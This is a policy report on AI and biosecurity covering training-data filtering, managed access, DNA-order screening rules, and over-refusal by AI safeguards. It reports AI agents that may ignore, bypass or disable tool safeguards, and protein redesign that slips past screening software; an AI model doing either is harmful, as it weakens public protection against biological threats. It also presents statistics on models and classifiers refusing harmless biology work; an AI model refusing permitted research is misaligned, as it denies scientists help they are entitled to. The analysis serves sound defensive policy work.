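A developer can try to keep a dangerous ability out of a model by leaving certain data out of its training. This safeguard suits open-weight models in particular, because users cannot switch it off. The evidence so far is mixed. Other researchers trained Evo 2 further and restored only a modest part of the ability its developers had tried to keep out. A better-funded team might restore more, and one experiment on one model is weak evidence about other tools.

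The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) adds that general AI systems could help users rebuild abilities that developers deliberately removed, or might imitate a restricted tool by drawing on published papers and open software. As these systems improve, data filtering will protect against fewer people. It can still delay misuse and force an attacker to do extra work, which makes it useful when it takes few resources to apply.

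Filtering training data also makes models less useful to scientists. A vaccine researcher studying how a human virus might change gets less help from a model that has learned nothing about such viruses. She can add the missing data herself if she has the skill and money, but she would be repeating work that the developer could have done once for everyone. NTI's *Research Agenda for Safeguarding AI Bio Capabilities* (2024) listed as open questions how well such safeguards work and how much they hinder other goals. Researchers have begun to test how well they work, but nobody seems to have measured how much useful work is lost.

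Some researchers propose controlling pathogen data at its source, by sorting it into levels according to how much each type could contribute to a dangerous ability and restricting the higher levels more tightly. Most data would remain open so that scientists could check and build on each other's results. These controls would work best for new data, because restricting a sequence that has been in a public database for years inconveniences honest researchers more than anyone who already has a copy.

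NIH already requires controlled access to some human genetic data to protect donors' privacy, and has proposed wider rules. A similar system for the most sensitive pathogen data could require scientists to apply for access and keep the data on secure computers. It would need quick decisions and an appeal process, or researchers with small budgets and no legal department would be at a disadvantage to large institutions. A US system would also achieve little if foreign databases published the same data.

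### Managed access, and AI agents that operate the tools

Under managed access, a developer keeps a tool on a server and checks who wants to use it and why. It can also record what users do and cut off accounts. Scientists outside the approved group cannot examine the tool closely, adapt it or confirm its results. For a small academic group, running the server and checking applicants could cost more than building the model did. A shared service paid for by research funders would be more realistic than expecting every laboratory to create its own.

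Managed access makes the most sense for the few tools with the greatest potential for misuse. A program that checks the quality of DNA data does not need the same controls as one that can redesign a virus. The Frontier Model Forum likewise excludes many analytic and defensive tools from its main concern.

The Forum's brief, published on 31 July 2026, focuses on general AI agents operating specialised tools. An agent can help to choose the right program, prepare the input, interpret the output and pass it to the next program. The Forum cites a RAND evaluation in which agents already completed initial tasks in selecting and operating several biological tools.

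The Forum is concerned that agents could give novices abilities that used to require specialist training, and that they could help experts combine tools to design something more dangerous than the general model or any single tool could produce alone. Evaluators who test the chatbot and the protein model separately might find neither alarming. The brief is preliminary and draws heavily on expert opinion, so it gives a reason to test these combinations but doesn't establish how dangerous they are.

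Agents also weaken the safeguards that developers build into individual tools. Experiments at RAND, which the Forum cites, suggest that an agent may ignore, bypass or disable these safeguards. The Forum therefore recommends protection at several points, including access restrictions, extra authorisation, activity records and human review for riskier tasks. Monitoring has to cover the programs an agent runs and the data it opens, because its conversation with the user may contain nothing suspicious.

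These recommendations put much of the work on the developers of general models, which include the Forum's own members. That is sensible because those companies have more money and staff than the academics who build most biology tools. The EU's AI Office could also ask about combinations of agents and biology tools now, since the AI Act already binds the developers of the largest general models. But if both the agent and the biology tool are open-weight, a user can run them together on a private computer without any company seeing it. The next chance to catch a dangerous project then comes when the user orders DNA or tries to use a laboratory.

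### RAND's "if-then" framework

Some specialists in biological tools also support Panjabi's principle of settling triggers and responses in advance. *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025) reports that the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, recommended such an approach in 2025 as an alternative to blanket restrictions based on hypothetical risks. Participants in a workshop reported in RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* also strongly supported it, and wanted specific, measurable signs of risk to replace broad scenarios.

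Lee and colleagues (2026) published *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* through RAND on 8 December 2026. They link several hazardous capabilities of biological tools to risk thresholds and match each with policy responses, including preparations governments can make before a tool reaches the threshold. They argue that no existing mechanism ties safeguards to specific advances in this technology, and that current governance cannot respond in near real time.

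Under a hypothetical rule of this kind, scientists could use a protein-design tool freely until an independent test found that it could disguise known toxins from the screening software that DNA sellers use. The sellers would then update their software, and funders would require managed access for the next version of the tool. The rule would not depend on the amount of computation behind the tool or on whether a company or a university developed it.

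This is a better basis for regulating biology models than a general ban or a compute threshold, but direct evidence is hard to get. The most convincing way to show that a model can design a more transmissible virus would be to make the virus and test it. The July policy adds to the difficulty by barring federal funding for that experiment, which nobody should want to do anyway. Since direct proof could come only from that experiment or an attack, regulators would have to set thresholds using harmless substitutes, such as viruses that infect bacteria, and accept that some conclusions about human pathogens will be wrong.

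If an open-weight tool is likely to come near a threshold, its developers also need to test it before publication, because a later requirement for managed access can apply only to new versions. Federal funders could require this testing in their grants, as they already require an assessment of laboratory work. The White House monitoring group could choose the tests and publish the thresholds, but it currently has no instructions to do either.

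### Accidents as well as attacks

Most proposals for AI and biology aim to stop people who intend harm. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, which Bhuvana Sudarshan and Rebecca Hersman published in August 2026, argues that governments should give more attention to accidents. Laboratory accidents have long happened in both legitimate research and illegal weapons programmes. AI is likely to increase the amount of biological work and the number of people who attempt it, so accidents could become more common even if nobody intends harm.

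Some of the newcomers will be what GovAI calls *gray zone* actors: hobbyists, poorly funded laboratories and new companies that handle dangerous material without proper safety systems. Even a few of them could greatly increase the number of accidents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that established laboratories run 900 risky projects a year and one in 1,000 has a serious accident, for an average of 0.9 accidents a year. If AI enables another 100 projects a year in laboratories where one in 100 has a serious accident, they add an average of one accident a year. The expected number of accidents more than doubles, although the number of projects rises by only 11%.

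GovAI proposes four first steps:

- Users would need a biosafety certificate, or similar assurance, to get managed access to AI models and other tools with high-risk biological abilities.
- A central registry would collect accidents and near misses in AI-related biology.
- Insurers, investors and research funders would consider a laboratory's safety standards before backing it.
- Self-driving laboratories would follow containment standards that specify when an experiment must stop for human review.

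The registry could be especially useful, because the incident rules for AI developers in California and the EU largely omit near misses. People will report mistakes only if doing so does not automatically bring punishment, so the registry's designers would have to keep reports used for learning as separate from enforcement as possible. The certificate is more likely to backfire, because a hobbyist who cannot get one can turn to an open-weight tool and receive no safety training. Cheap courses and access to a supervised laboratory would give such people a reason to come forward.

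Better biosafety also makes some attacks harder. Secure storage and records of who handles an agent protect against both spills and theft, and safety inspections can expose unauthorised work. But skilled attackers can follow every safety rule until they release the agent. GovAI therefore treats biosafety as a foundation for other defences, not a substitute for them.

NIH is already revising its safety rules, though for reasons that go well beyond AI. Its current guidelines cover work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. A draft in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would extend them to biohazards generally and reduce paperwork for low-risk research. According to a comparison by NIH (2026), the new scope would include toxins and natural agents that cause human disease. Institutions would have to report confirmed or possible laboratory infections, releases that could endanger the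 community, and any incident in laboratories at the two highest containment levels.

NIH stopped accepting public comments on 19 October 2026 and had not issued a final policy by mid-November. The final policy will apply only to institutions that receive NIH support, and few of the hobbyists and start-ups that GovAI discusses do.

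## The US rules on screening DNA orders

Hobbyists, start-ups and university teams that want to build an organism from a computer design usually have to buy DNA first, and most order it online from companies that make it to specification. *DNA-order screening* means checking the sequence and the customer's details before shipping the order. Some American companies have done this voluntarily for about two decades. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that will require federally funded scientists to buy only from companies whose screening meets a government standard. The policy places no duty on AI developers, although the heads of several of the largest had asked Congress for a wider rule five months earlier.

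### What happens to an order

Details vary between sellers, but the basic steps have changed little since the industry wrote its first protocols. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, describe them roughly as follows:

1. The customer sends the sequence with a name, institution, address and contact details. A customer who knows that the order contains a *sequence of concern*, a stretch of genetic code linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin, can say so and supply evidence of the planned research.
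2. Software compares the order with databases of known sequences. It also works out which protein the DNA would produce, because different stretches of DNA can encode the same protein.
3. If the software finds a worrying match, an expert at the company decides whether the match matters.
4. The company verifies the customer's identity. For a sequence of concern it also looks for evidence that the customer has a legitimate use for it.
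5. The company ships the order or refuses it. If it cannot settle its doubts, it contacts the FBI.
6. The company keeps a record, often for eight years, which is how long prosecutors have to charge someone with possessing a biological agent for no peaceful reason.

Suppose a university toxicologist and a newly registered company order the same piece of a toxin gene. The software flags both orders, so the seller checks each customer before deciding whether to ship. The toxicologist has published on the toxin and her employer confirms the project, so the seller ships the DNA. The new company gives a purpose that does not fit its business and asks for an odd delivery arrangement, so the seller refuses and may report it.

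Deciding what should count as a sequence of concern is hard because most genes in a dangerous bacterium do ordinary jobs that harmless bacteria also need done. Federal guidance from 2010 told sellers to follow up on any order that resembled a regulated pathogen or toxin more closely than anything else, which catches many of these ordinary genes. According to Epstein and colleagues, the final version of a 2024 federal framework narrowed the target to genes known to contribute to disease or toxicity. This avoids many false alarms, but it can miss a harmful gene whose function is unknown.

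False alarms are expensive because experts have to review them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a seller receives 50,000 orders a month, its software flags 1% of them, and an expert spends an hour on each flagged order. The reviews would take 500 hours a month, or about three full-time employees. A more sensitive setting that flags 3% would require about nine. The price of DNA has fallen steadily while the cost of an expert's time has not, so review takes a growing share of what a seller earns.

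In 2009 two of the largest manufacturers tried to avoid this cost by proposing an automatic check against a fixed list of dangerous sequences, with no human review. The check would have been faster and cheaper, but less thorough than what many firms already did, and the two companies withdrew the proposal within months.

### From voluntary checks to the 2024 framework

In 2002 scientists at Stony Brook, New York, made a working poliovirus from synthetic genetic material, without using any live virus. Four years later a reporter from *The Guardian* used an invented company name to order a short fragment of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a house in London. Both events showed that a buyer might get around the controls on live pathogens by ordering DNA instead.

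Five DNA sellers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common screening protocol. The US health department issued its voluntary guidance the next year. Most large firms came to screen their orders, but smaller ones did so inconsistently. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known providers worldwide have screening that an outsider can identify.

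Voluntary screening also puts the firms that do it at a disadvantage. Beal and Alexanian (2025) explain in *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* that a company that screens its orders spends time and money doing so, which lets a less careful competitor offer lower prices and faster delivery. A rule that applies to every seller removes that advantage, which is why much of the industry has asked for one.

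President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI led to a partial rule, a 2024 framework that would have required scientists with federal life-science funding to buy DNA from sellers that declared they followed it. The first stage was due to begin on 26 April 2025. Nine days later, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework, but they took 18 months. In the meantime, Epstein and colleagues heard from researchers who disagreed about whether even the older voluntary guidance still applied.

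| US instrument | Legal force | Shortest sequence to check | Who vouches for the seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 guidance | Voluntary | 200 bases | The seller |
| 2023 guidance | Voluntary | 50 bases | The seller |
| 2024 framework | Condition of federal funding; replaced | 200 bases, then 50 from October 2026 | The seller |
| November 2026 policy | Condition of federal funding; in full force from October 2027 | 50 bases | Federal agencies |

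Sellers find short DNA sequences harder to judge because they occur in many organisms by chance. The genetic code has four letters, called bases, so a sequence of 10 bases has 4¹⁰ possible versions, or about a million, and a particular one will turn up in most genomes. A sequence of 50 has about 10³⁰ versions, so a match of that length is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Biologists also routinely use pieces of about 20 bases, so checking them all would greatly increase the number of false alarms.

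### The November 2026 policy

The *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* directly binds anyone who receives federal life-science funding, including partners who get a share of another institution's grant. They must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, only from "Adherent Suppliers". According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, a supplier qualifies only if it screens every order of 50 bases or more with a system that NIST, the federal standards agency, has verified. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

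The health department, working with the agriculture department, will publish a list of approved suppliers. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions, says that manufacturers, providers and resellers can meet the requirements jointly. A small reseller could therefore rely on a larger partner's system.

NIST's role is the biggest change from the 2024 framework. NIST will write the standards for checking sequences and customers, and maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them. It will also test screening systems and suppliers by trying to find their weaknesses. Until now a seller could choose its own software and declare it good enough, so two sellers could judge the same order differently without either breaking a rule.

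In another change, the verified screening systems will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, while suppliers will report concerns they cannot resolve. An investigator might then notice a pattern that no single seller could see, if the reports are detailed enough and someone has time to read them. Customers have reason to worry about this reporting, because an unpublished sequence can be a valuable trade secret. Technical measures can limit the exposure. For example, SecureDNA, a free system that began at MIT, encrypts both the order and the database of dangerous sequences before comparing them.

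*Benchtop synthesisers* are machines that let a laboratory make its own DNA instead of ordering it from a seller. The 2024 framework covered sales of these machines. The new policy also requires them to run only jobs that a verified screening system has authorised. It allows limited offline use only under conditions that NIST has verified.

The penalties resemble those in the July policy on dangerous research, including up to five years without federal funding. One person's violation can also count against the whole institution, so a single order from an unapproved seller could put other laboratories' grants at risk. Universities therefore have a strong reason to control purchasing centrally.

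The requirements take effect in phases over 340 days, ending on 11 October 2027. After that, a biologist who orders a 300-base gene fragment must choose from the public list of approved suppliers, and the supplier must send the order to a verified screening system. If she orders a 20-base fragment, she must still use an approved supplier, but the policy does not require the sequence to be screened.

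### Short sequences, older machines and NIST's workload

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relays comments made to the journal *Science* by three American specialists, who welcomed parts of the policy and criticised others. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thinks the policy will make DNA harder to misuse, but he objects to the 50-base minimum because someone planning an attack might exploit the exemption for shorter pieces.

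Lowering the minimum would bring back false alarms. Sellers could instead examine a customer's orders together, as the second stage of the 2024 framework would have required from October 2026. Esvelt's concern is well founded either way. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, say that because of new laboratory techniques, screening gene-length orders is no longer enough by itself. They work for Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that campaigns for screening, so they have little reason to exaggerate its weaknesses. The policy calls for a review at least every four years, which is a long time to keep a fixed minimum when the field is changing so quickly.

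Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the rules on benchtop machines apply only to new ones. Many older machines are already in laboratories, and the policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy-backs but does not require it. The rule should at least stop the number of unprotected machines from growing, and old ones will eventually wear out. But Monrad and colleagues consider secure benchtop machines necessary to their strategy, and as far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing them. Public money for buy-backs would be a more direct remedy than waiting for old machines to wear out.

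Gronvall also notes that the policy applies only in the United States, and that scientists can alter organisms in many ways without ordering synthetic DNA. She thinks screening is necessary but wants more spending on vaccines, hospital preparedness and other defences that would help in any pandemic. Supporters of screening mostly accept these points. Sentinel Bio is starting a programme on other parts of the supply chain, including live pathogens, automated laboratories and companies that do experiments for hire.

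Endy worries most about NIST, which has a lot to do in a short time and whose duties under the policy are "subject to the availability of funding". Biden's order of October 2023 gave NIST similar tasks, and Epstein and colleagues found that it had not produced the required specifications or guides when Trump cancelled the order 15 months later. NIST starts from a better position this time because an international screening standard has existed since 2024 and NIST has been developing ways to measure what screening software can detect. But a delay would do more harm this time, because suppliers can't be approved without verified screening systems, and officials would have to postpone the purchasing rule or leave scientists with nowhere to buy DNA.

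Esvelt also expects a lot of extra work for biosafety officers at research institutions. Epstein and colleagues describe the view of some specialists that screening requirements are largely for show, because institutions with federal grants already supervise their laboratories. This is a reasonable criticism of a rule that covers only those institutions, but a much weaker argument against extending the checks to buyers whom nobody supervises.

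### The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act

Privately funded companies, laboratories and individuals can still buy from any seller, and *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that a quarter of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Sellers with both federally and privately funded customers may well apply the same checks to everyone, as Esvelt hopes, but those with only privately funded customers have little reason to pay for the checks.

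The public list helps honest scientists decide where to buy, but it could also make this gap easier to exploit by revealing which sellers are not on it. Monrad and colleagues want enough uncertainty that a bad actor cannot easily tell which companies might let an order through. If every company selling in the United States had to screen, a public list would reveal much less.

Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 (S. 3741) in January. It would require every company that sells synthetic DNA, RNA or benchtop synthesizers in the United States to check for sequences of concern and verify that customers who order them are legitimate. The Commerce Department would list those sequences, with special attention to any that could create a pathogen with pandemic potential.

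The November policy affects sellers through conditions on their customers' federal grants. The bill would regulate the sale itself, so a privately funded drug company that orders part of a virus gene would go through the same checks as a university with a federal grant. Most companies could easily prove their legitimacy. An independent researcher without an employer or publications would find it harder, though the 2010 guidance already suggested that sellers could ask for references.

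*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) describes the bill as the first bipartisan one to require screening in the private sector and says it includes a concrete enforcement mechanism. Because the duty would fall on sellers, officials could act against a company that skipped the checks, without first finding a grant recipient who had bought from it.

The bill would also give the White House 90 days to assess how well federal oversight of biosecurity works as a whole, who is responsible for what and where agencies lack resources. Writing for the Federation of American Scientists in *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step*, Evans, Lim and Jeffery (2026) expect the assessment to lead to executive action or new legislation, and perhaps to a central office for biological risks. They admit that 90 days is ambitious for a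 review involving so many agencies, but prefer it to another slow study.

The bill had not become law by mid-November and will lapse in January unless it passes before then. A bipartisan House bill, H.R. 10197, faces the same deadline. NTI wants the sponsors to merge the two bills and aim for passage early in the new Congress. In NTI's version, the Commerce Department would have a year to issue binding rules and would review them every two years. NIST would test the screening software, including against AI-designed sequences. The duties would also apply to resellers and to sales to foreign customers.

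Large DNA makers support legislation, which is unusual for companies facing new rules and deserves some suspicion. Mehta and Hopkins warn that the law could protect established firms from competition, because they can afford compliance more easily than new ones. Free screening software and clear public standards would reduce that risk, since a small seller could use an existing system instead of building its own.

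A federal law would also have some effect overseas, because it would cover foreign companies that sell to American customers. The United States buys 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA, and Mehta and Hopkins think American rules could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders. That estimate depends on foreign sellers applying the same checks to customers elsewhere, but a company could choose to screen only its American orders.

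Britain's screening guidance is voluntary, while the European Union and New Zealand have proposed making screening compulsory. The British guidance, published in October 2024, covers the whole market. It asks sellers to check sequences and customers, and asks both parties to keep records of sensitive orders for at least three years. The EU's proposed Biotech Act would apply to everyone who sells synthetic DNA there, with audits by member states and penalties of up to 5% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect it to be adopted in 2027. If it passes unchanged, it will go further than the American policy by covering private buyers. New Zealand's Gene Technology Bill has stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms. China has no national rule on screening, although two of its major DNA makers, BGI and Tsingke, take part in the industry consortium.

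### How well screening works, and what AI does to it

In 2024 Esvelt and two colleagues tested DNA sellers with disguised orders related to the 1918 pandemic influenza virus. Of the 38 companies, 36 were willing to supply the DNA. The consortium called the study misleading, saying that its members had carried out their checks correctly and that the companies knew the orders came from well-known laboratories at MIT.

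If the consortium is right, the test shows little about what a stranger could have bought. It does suggest that suppliers give a lot of weight to a respected institution's name. That is a different weakness, because a dishonest employee or someone with a stolen account could also order under that name. NIST's tests of suppliers should therefore include orders that appear to come from trusted customers.

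AI makes the sequence check harder. Screening software mainly detects sequences that resemble known threats, and protein-design tools can produce proteins that look unfamiliar. In October 2025, a Microsoft-led team that included DNA sellers and screening companies showed that AI could help redesign harmful proteins so that some screening tools missed them. The team also helped develop a fix. In a second test, the repaired tools flagged about 97% of the malicious sequences, according to Epstein and colleagues.

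That is a good result for a software update, and it shows that AI researchers and DNA sellers can fix a weakness together before anyone is known to have exploited it. But the 97% applies only to the designs this team tried. Future design tools may produce proteins that are harder to recognise, so the test has to be repeated as the tools improve. Mehta and Hopkins want standards that measure what screening software can detect, because a fixed list of dangerous sequences could quickly become obsolete. Reporting also helps, because someone who kept submitting dangerous designs would probably set off several alarms before one got through, and under the new policy the FBI would hear about those alarms.

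NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes another approach, Google DeepMind's SynthID Bio. It is a proof of concept for *watermarking*, which puts a hidden mark in AI-generated proteins without impairing their function. A DNA seller could use the mark to identify a design's source. The absence of a mark would prove nothing, because a user could choose a design tool that does not add one. Watermarks are therefore more likely to help sellers approve legitimate orders quickly than to expose dangerous ones.

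### Why AI companies want DNA sellers to screen

In June 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI signed an open letter, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Meta's AI chief Alexandr Wang, Esvelt, Endy and the heads of several DNA makers also signed. They asked Congress to pass a screening requirement that session, and suggested that states consider their own rules based on existing federal and industry guidelines. The Foundation for American Innovation helped to organise the letter.

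The signatories describe the evidence about AI's present effect on biological threats as "genuinely mixed". They argue that models are improving quickly and may weaken the knowledge barriers that have kept most people from making biological weapons. They also want sellers to record every order, so that investigators can trace a threat that gets past the first check. Knowing that orders are traceable might deter some people from placing them.

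The letter is convenient for AI companies because it asks Congress to regulate another industry, even though AI products may increase the danger it addresses. DNA sellers would pay for the software, expert reviews and record-keeping, while the letter proposes no requirements for the companies that train the models. Legislators who wanted to appear active on AI and biology could pass a screening law without regulating AI developers.

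There are good reasons not to dismiss the letter on those grounds. People were arguing for screening before modern chatbots existed, and many of the people it would burden signed the letter. A universal rule would also help responsible DNA sellers, because careless ones could no longer undercut them on price. A week after the letter, Anthropic proposed binding duties for AI developers, so that company, at least, was not treating screening as a substitute for regulation of its own models.

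The strongest reason to support screening is that a DNA seller can stop a dangerous order no matter which AI model, if any, the customer used. Digital designs have to become physical material before they can cause disease, and there are far fewer DNA sellers than AI users. Screening also restricts honest scientists less than many alternatives do, since most orders contain nothing dangerous.

By 2030, Monrad and colleagues want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of suppliers to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. If the 90% refers to the suppliers that screen, meeting both goals at the minimum would mean that 72% of all suppliers (0.8 × 0.9) screened effectively and more than a quarter did not. A person turned away by one company could try another, so reporting and record-keeping matter as well as refusal.

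Monrad and colleagues also warn that increasingly capable AI agents may make many current screening methods inadequate unless those methods are improved, and they would give screening lower priority if it became less reliable. This is the best argument against letting screening replace duties on AI developers. The models that make screening more important may also make it easier to defeat, and DNA sellers cannot solve that problem alone. Developers know what their unreleased models can do, so they could test them against screening software and warn its makers before release. Congress could require this alongside a screening law, and the companies whose products create the extra work would then pay part of the cost.

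Model safeguards and DNA screening tend to fail in different circumstances. Safeguards are weakest for open-weight models, while screening offers little protection against someone who owns an older benchtop DNA synthesizer or finds a careless seller. An attacker who has to get past both is less likely to succeed than one who faces either alone. If screening became reliable and covered every buyer, developers would have a better case for letting their models answer more questions about ordinary biology, because a dangerous answer would be less likely to lead to a dangerous organism.

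## AI models that refuse ordinary biology questions

An AI company with millions of conversations a day has to let software decide within seconds which requests to block, whereas a DNA seller can have an expert review each suspicious order. The software often stops harmless work. Soon after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, Rob Patro of the genomics software group COMBINE-lab asked it to plan a rewrite, in another programming language, of a program that measures gene activity from RNA data. According to *Fable is not a useful model* (Patro, 2026), the safeguards immediately flagged the request and gave him the option of sending it to an older model.

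*Over-refusal* is the blocking or refusal of a harmless request. The evidence shows that it hampers some civilian biology, mainly in fields close to dangerous pathogens and toxins, and mainly with models with the strictest safeguards. Nobody has measured how much research is lost as a result.

### Two layers of refusal

To prevent dangerous answers, developers train the main model to decline harmful requests. Many also run a safeguard classifier, usually a smaller AI system, to monitor the conversation. If the classifier flags a question before it reaches the main model, the main model doesn't assess it, even though it might have judged the question correctly.

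*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on independent tests of Fable 5, reports that flagged questions never reached the model. In Anthropic's own apps, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and in other cases the user got a refusal. Anthropic's programming tool recorded the switch in a separate log, not in the answer, so a laboratory comparing results had to check which model had produced each one.

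To build the classifier, Anthropic writes a set of rules that separate allowed from blocked content, creates training examples from the rules and trains the classifier on them. It also adds a safety margin, so the classifier blocks some questions that are very probably harmless. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples of why the boundary is hard to draw. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom.

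Better classifiers make fewer mistakes, but none can distinguish between identical questions asked for different reasons. A developer that blocks every dangerous question about a toxin will therefore also block some people working on an antidote.

### Ten malicious conversations in a million

When malicious users are rare, even a classifier with a small error rate can block far more harmless conversations than malicious ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of 1,000,000 biology conversations are malicious, and that a classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It would stop 9 or 10 malicious conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones. The table also assumes that each wrongly blocked conversation wastes $20 worth of the user's time.

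| | 1% of harmless conversations blocked | 0.1% blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious conversations stopped | 9 or 10 | 9 or 10 |
| Harmless conversations stopped | about 10,000 | about 1,000 |
| Harmless ones stopped for each malicious one | about 1,050 | about 105 |
| Cost to users for each malicious one stopped | about $21,000 | about $2,100 |

Even at the lower error rate, more than 99% of the people the classifier flags are innocent. A flag is therefore poor evidence against any particular user, although it may be a good reason to withhold an answer.

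Whether blocking is worthwhile depends on the expected harm from a missed case. If a malicious conversation that gets through has a one in a million chance of leading to an outbreak that costs $1 trillion, the expected harm is $1 million, and blocking is worthwhile at either error rate. If the chance is one in 100 million, the expected harm is $10,000, and blocking is worthwhile only at the lower rate. If the chance is one in a billion, the expected harm is $1,000, and blocking is not worthwhile at either rate. Nobody knows which of these figures is closest, so sensible people can disagree about whether a given classifier is too strict.

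Developers can reduce mistaken refusals by loosening the classifier, which usually lets more malicious conversations through, or by building a better one, which takes time and computing power.

A classifier with a low average error rate can also block specialists far more often than other users. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's early research on the method, found that its classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of questions from a general chemistry test but 26% of those from a graduate-level one. Larger classifiers generally made fewer mistakes. These figures are from January 2025 and concern chemistry, so they don't describe current biology filters. But the same pattern in biology would explain why the public rarely notices a problem that some scientists meet every day. If virologists held 2% of the harmless conversations, and a classifier blocked 26% of theirs and 0.5% of everyone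 else's, the overall rate would still be about 1%.

### What BioTIER measures

A developer could get a perfect safety score by refusing every biology question, so a useful test has to count both kinds of error. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, describe a benchmark from SecureBio that does this. Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote its 542 questions and sorted them into three tiers:

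- *Catastrophe Avoidance* has 249 questions on the most dangerous topics. A model should refuse these for all ordinary users.
- *Biomedical Dual-Use Research of Concern* has 149 questions about legitimate research that someone could exploit. A model should refuse these for the general public and answer them for verified scientists.
- *Related Biology* has 144 harmless questions. A model should always answer them, including those that touch on risky subjects at a basic or widely known level.

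The first score is the share of the 398 questions in the two hazardous tiers that a model refuses, and the second is the share of the 144 harmless questions that it answers. SecureBio asked each of 52 models from 10 developers every question ten times. Three other AI models judged most of the replies, and they counted a reply as a refusal if it offered only general background instead of what the user asked for.

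| Developer and model | Hazardous questions refused | Harmless questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% | 76% |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 | 95% | 86–89% |
| xAI, Grok 4.20 | 80%, then 68% in July | 95–98% |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | 67%, then 52% in July | 98–100% |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46%, then 74% in July | 98–100% |
| OpenAI, GPT-oss 120B (open-weight) | 47% | 98–100% |
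| Mistral, three models | 9–10% | close to 100% |

Anthropic's most capable models refused the most questions, both hazardous and ordinary. Its small model Haiku 4.5 refused only 41% of the hazardous questions, because the company concentrates its protection on the models that could give the most help. The four strictest models still answered some hazardous questions, and more than 40% of those were on a single topic, which Marshall and colleagues do not name.

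Gemini 3.1 Pro is the best evidence that a model can be made safer without becoming much less useful. Between May and July, its refusal rate on hazardous questions rose by 28 percentage points, apparently because Google added or tightened a filter, while its score on harmless questions changed by no more than about two points. This suggests that some of the over-refusal by other companies' models comes from where those companies set the threshold for refusing, and isn't necessary for protection.

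In July, SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* called over-refusal "a minority failure mode", which was a fair summary of the 52 models it covered. But on 29 October, Claude Opus 5.5 answered only 37.3% of the 144 harmless questions (about 54), roughly half the share answered by the strictest model in the July paper. A week later it answered 56.7% (about 82), according to SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), while its refusal rate for hazardous questions stayed near 99%. SecureBio attributes the change to the filter around the model, so Anthropic had been blocking many harmless questions without any visible gain in safety on this test.

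Ten of the 24 harmless topics were chosen because they were close to the boundary, and in the July results the strictest models' mistakes clustered there. The scores therefore do not mean that Opus 5.5 refuses 43% of ordinary biology questions. A student asking about photosynthesis would be much more likely to get an answer.

The benchmark understates the problem for professional virologists, however. It scores refusals of the 149 middle-tier questions as correct because it treats every question as coming from a member of the public. A model can therefore score higher by refusing questions that a virologist without verified access has good reason to ask.

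BioTIER uses only single questions in English, does not test attempts to get around the safeguards, and does not grade whether the answers were right. Several AI companies helped fund its development but had no say in the questions or the analysis. Some developers now run the test themselves. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection says its own model scored 64.6% on the hazardous questions, second among the 13 models it compared.

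### Wording and biology

Scientists increasingly give AI agents whole tasks, such as analysing a data file or designing a protein, and a block at any step can end the task. If a filter wrongly blocked 2% of steps at random, an agent would finish a 50-step task only 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰).

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin et al., 2026) tested AI agents on 61 routine analyses adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks that concealed a hazard. Across 16 combinations of model and software, the agents refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Nearly all refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones. One routine task was to design molecules that bind to a cobra toxin, as researchers do when developing antivenom.

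Most refusals came from the companies' filters. GPT-5.5's filter stopped 40% of the routine tasks, and the model itself declined another 4%. Wintermute and colleagues conclude that the filters respond mainly to the wording of a request and much less to the biology behind it. A filter can therefore block a scientist's request because it uses the normal vocabulary of infectious disease, and miss a real hazard described in neutral terms.

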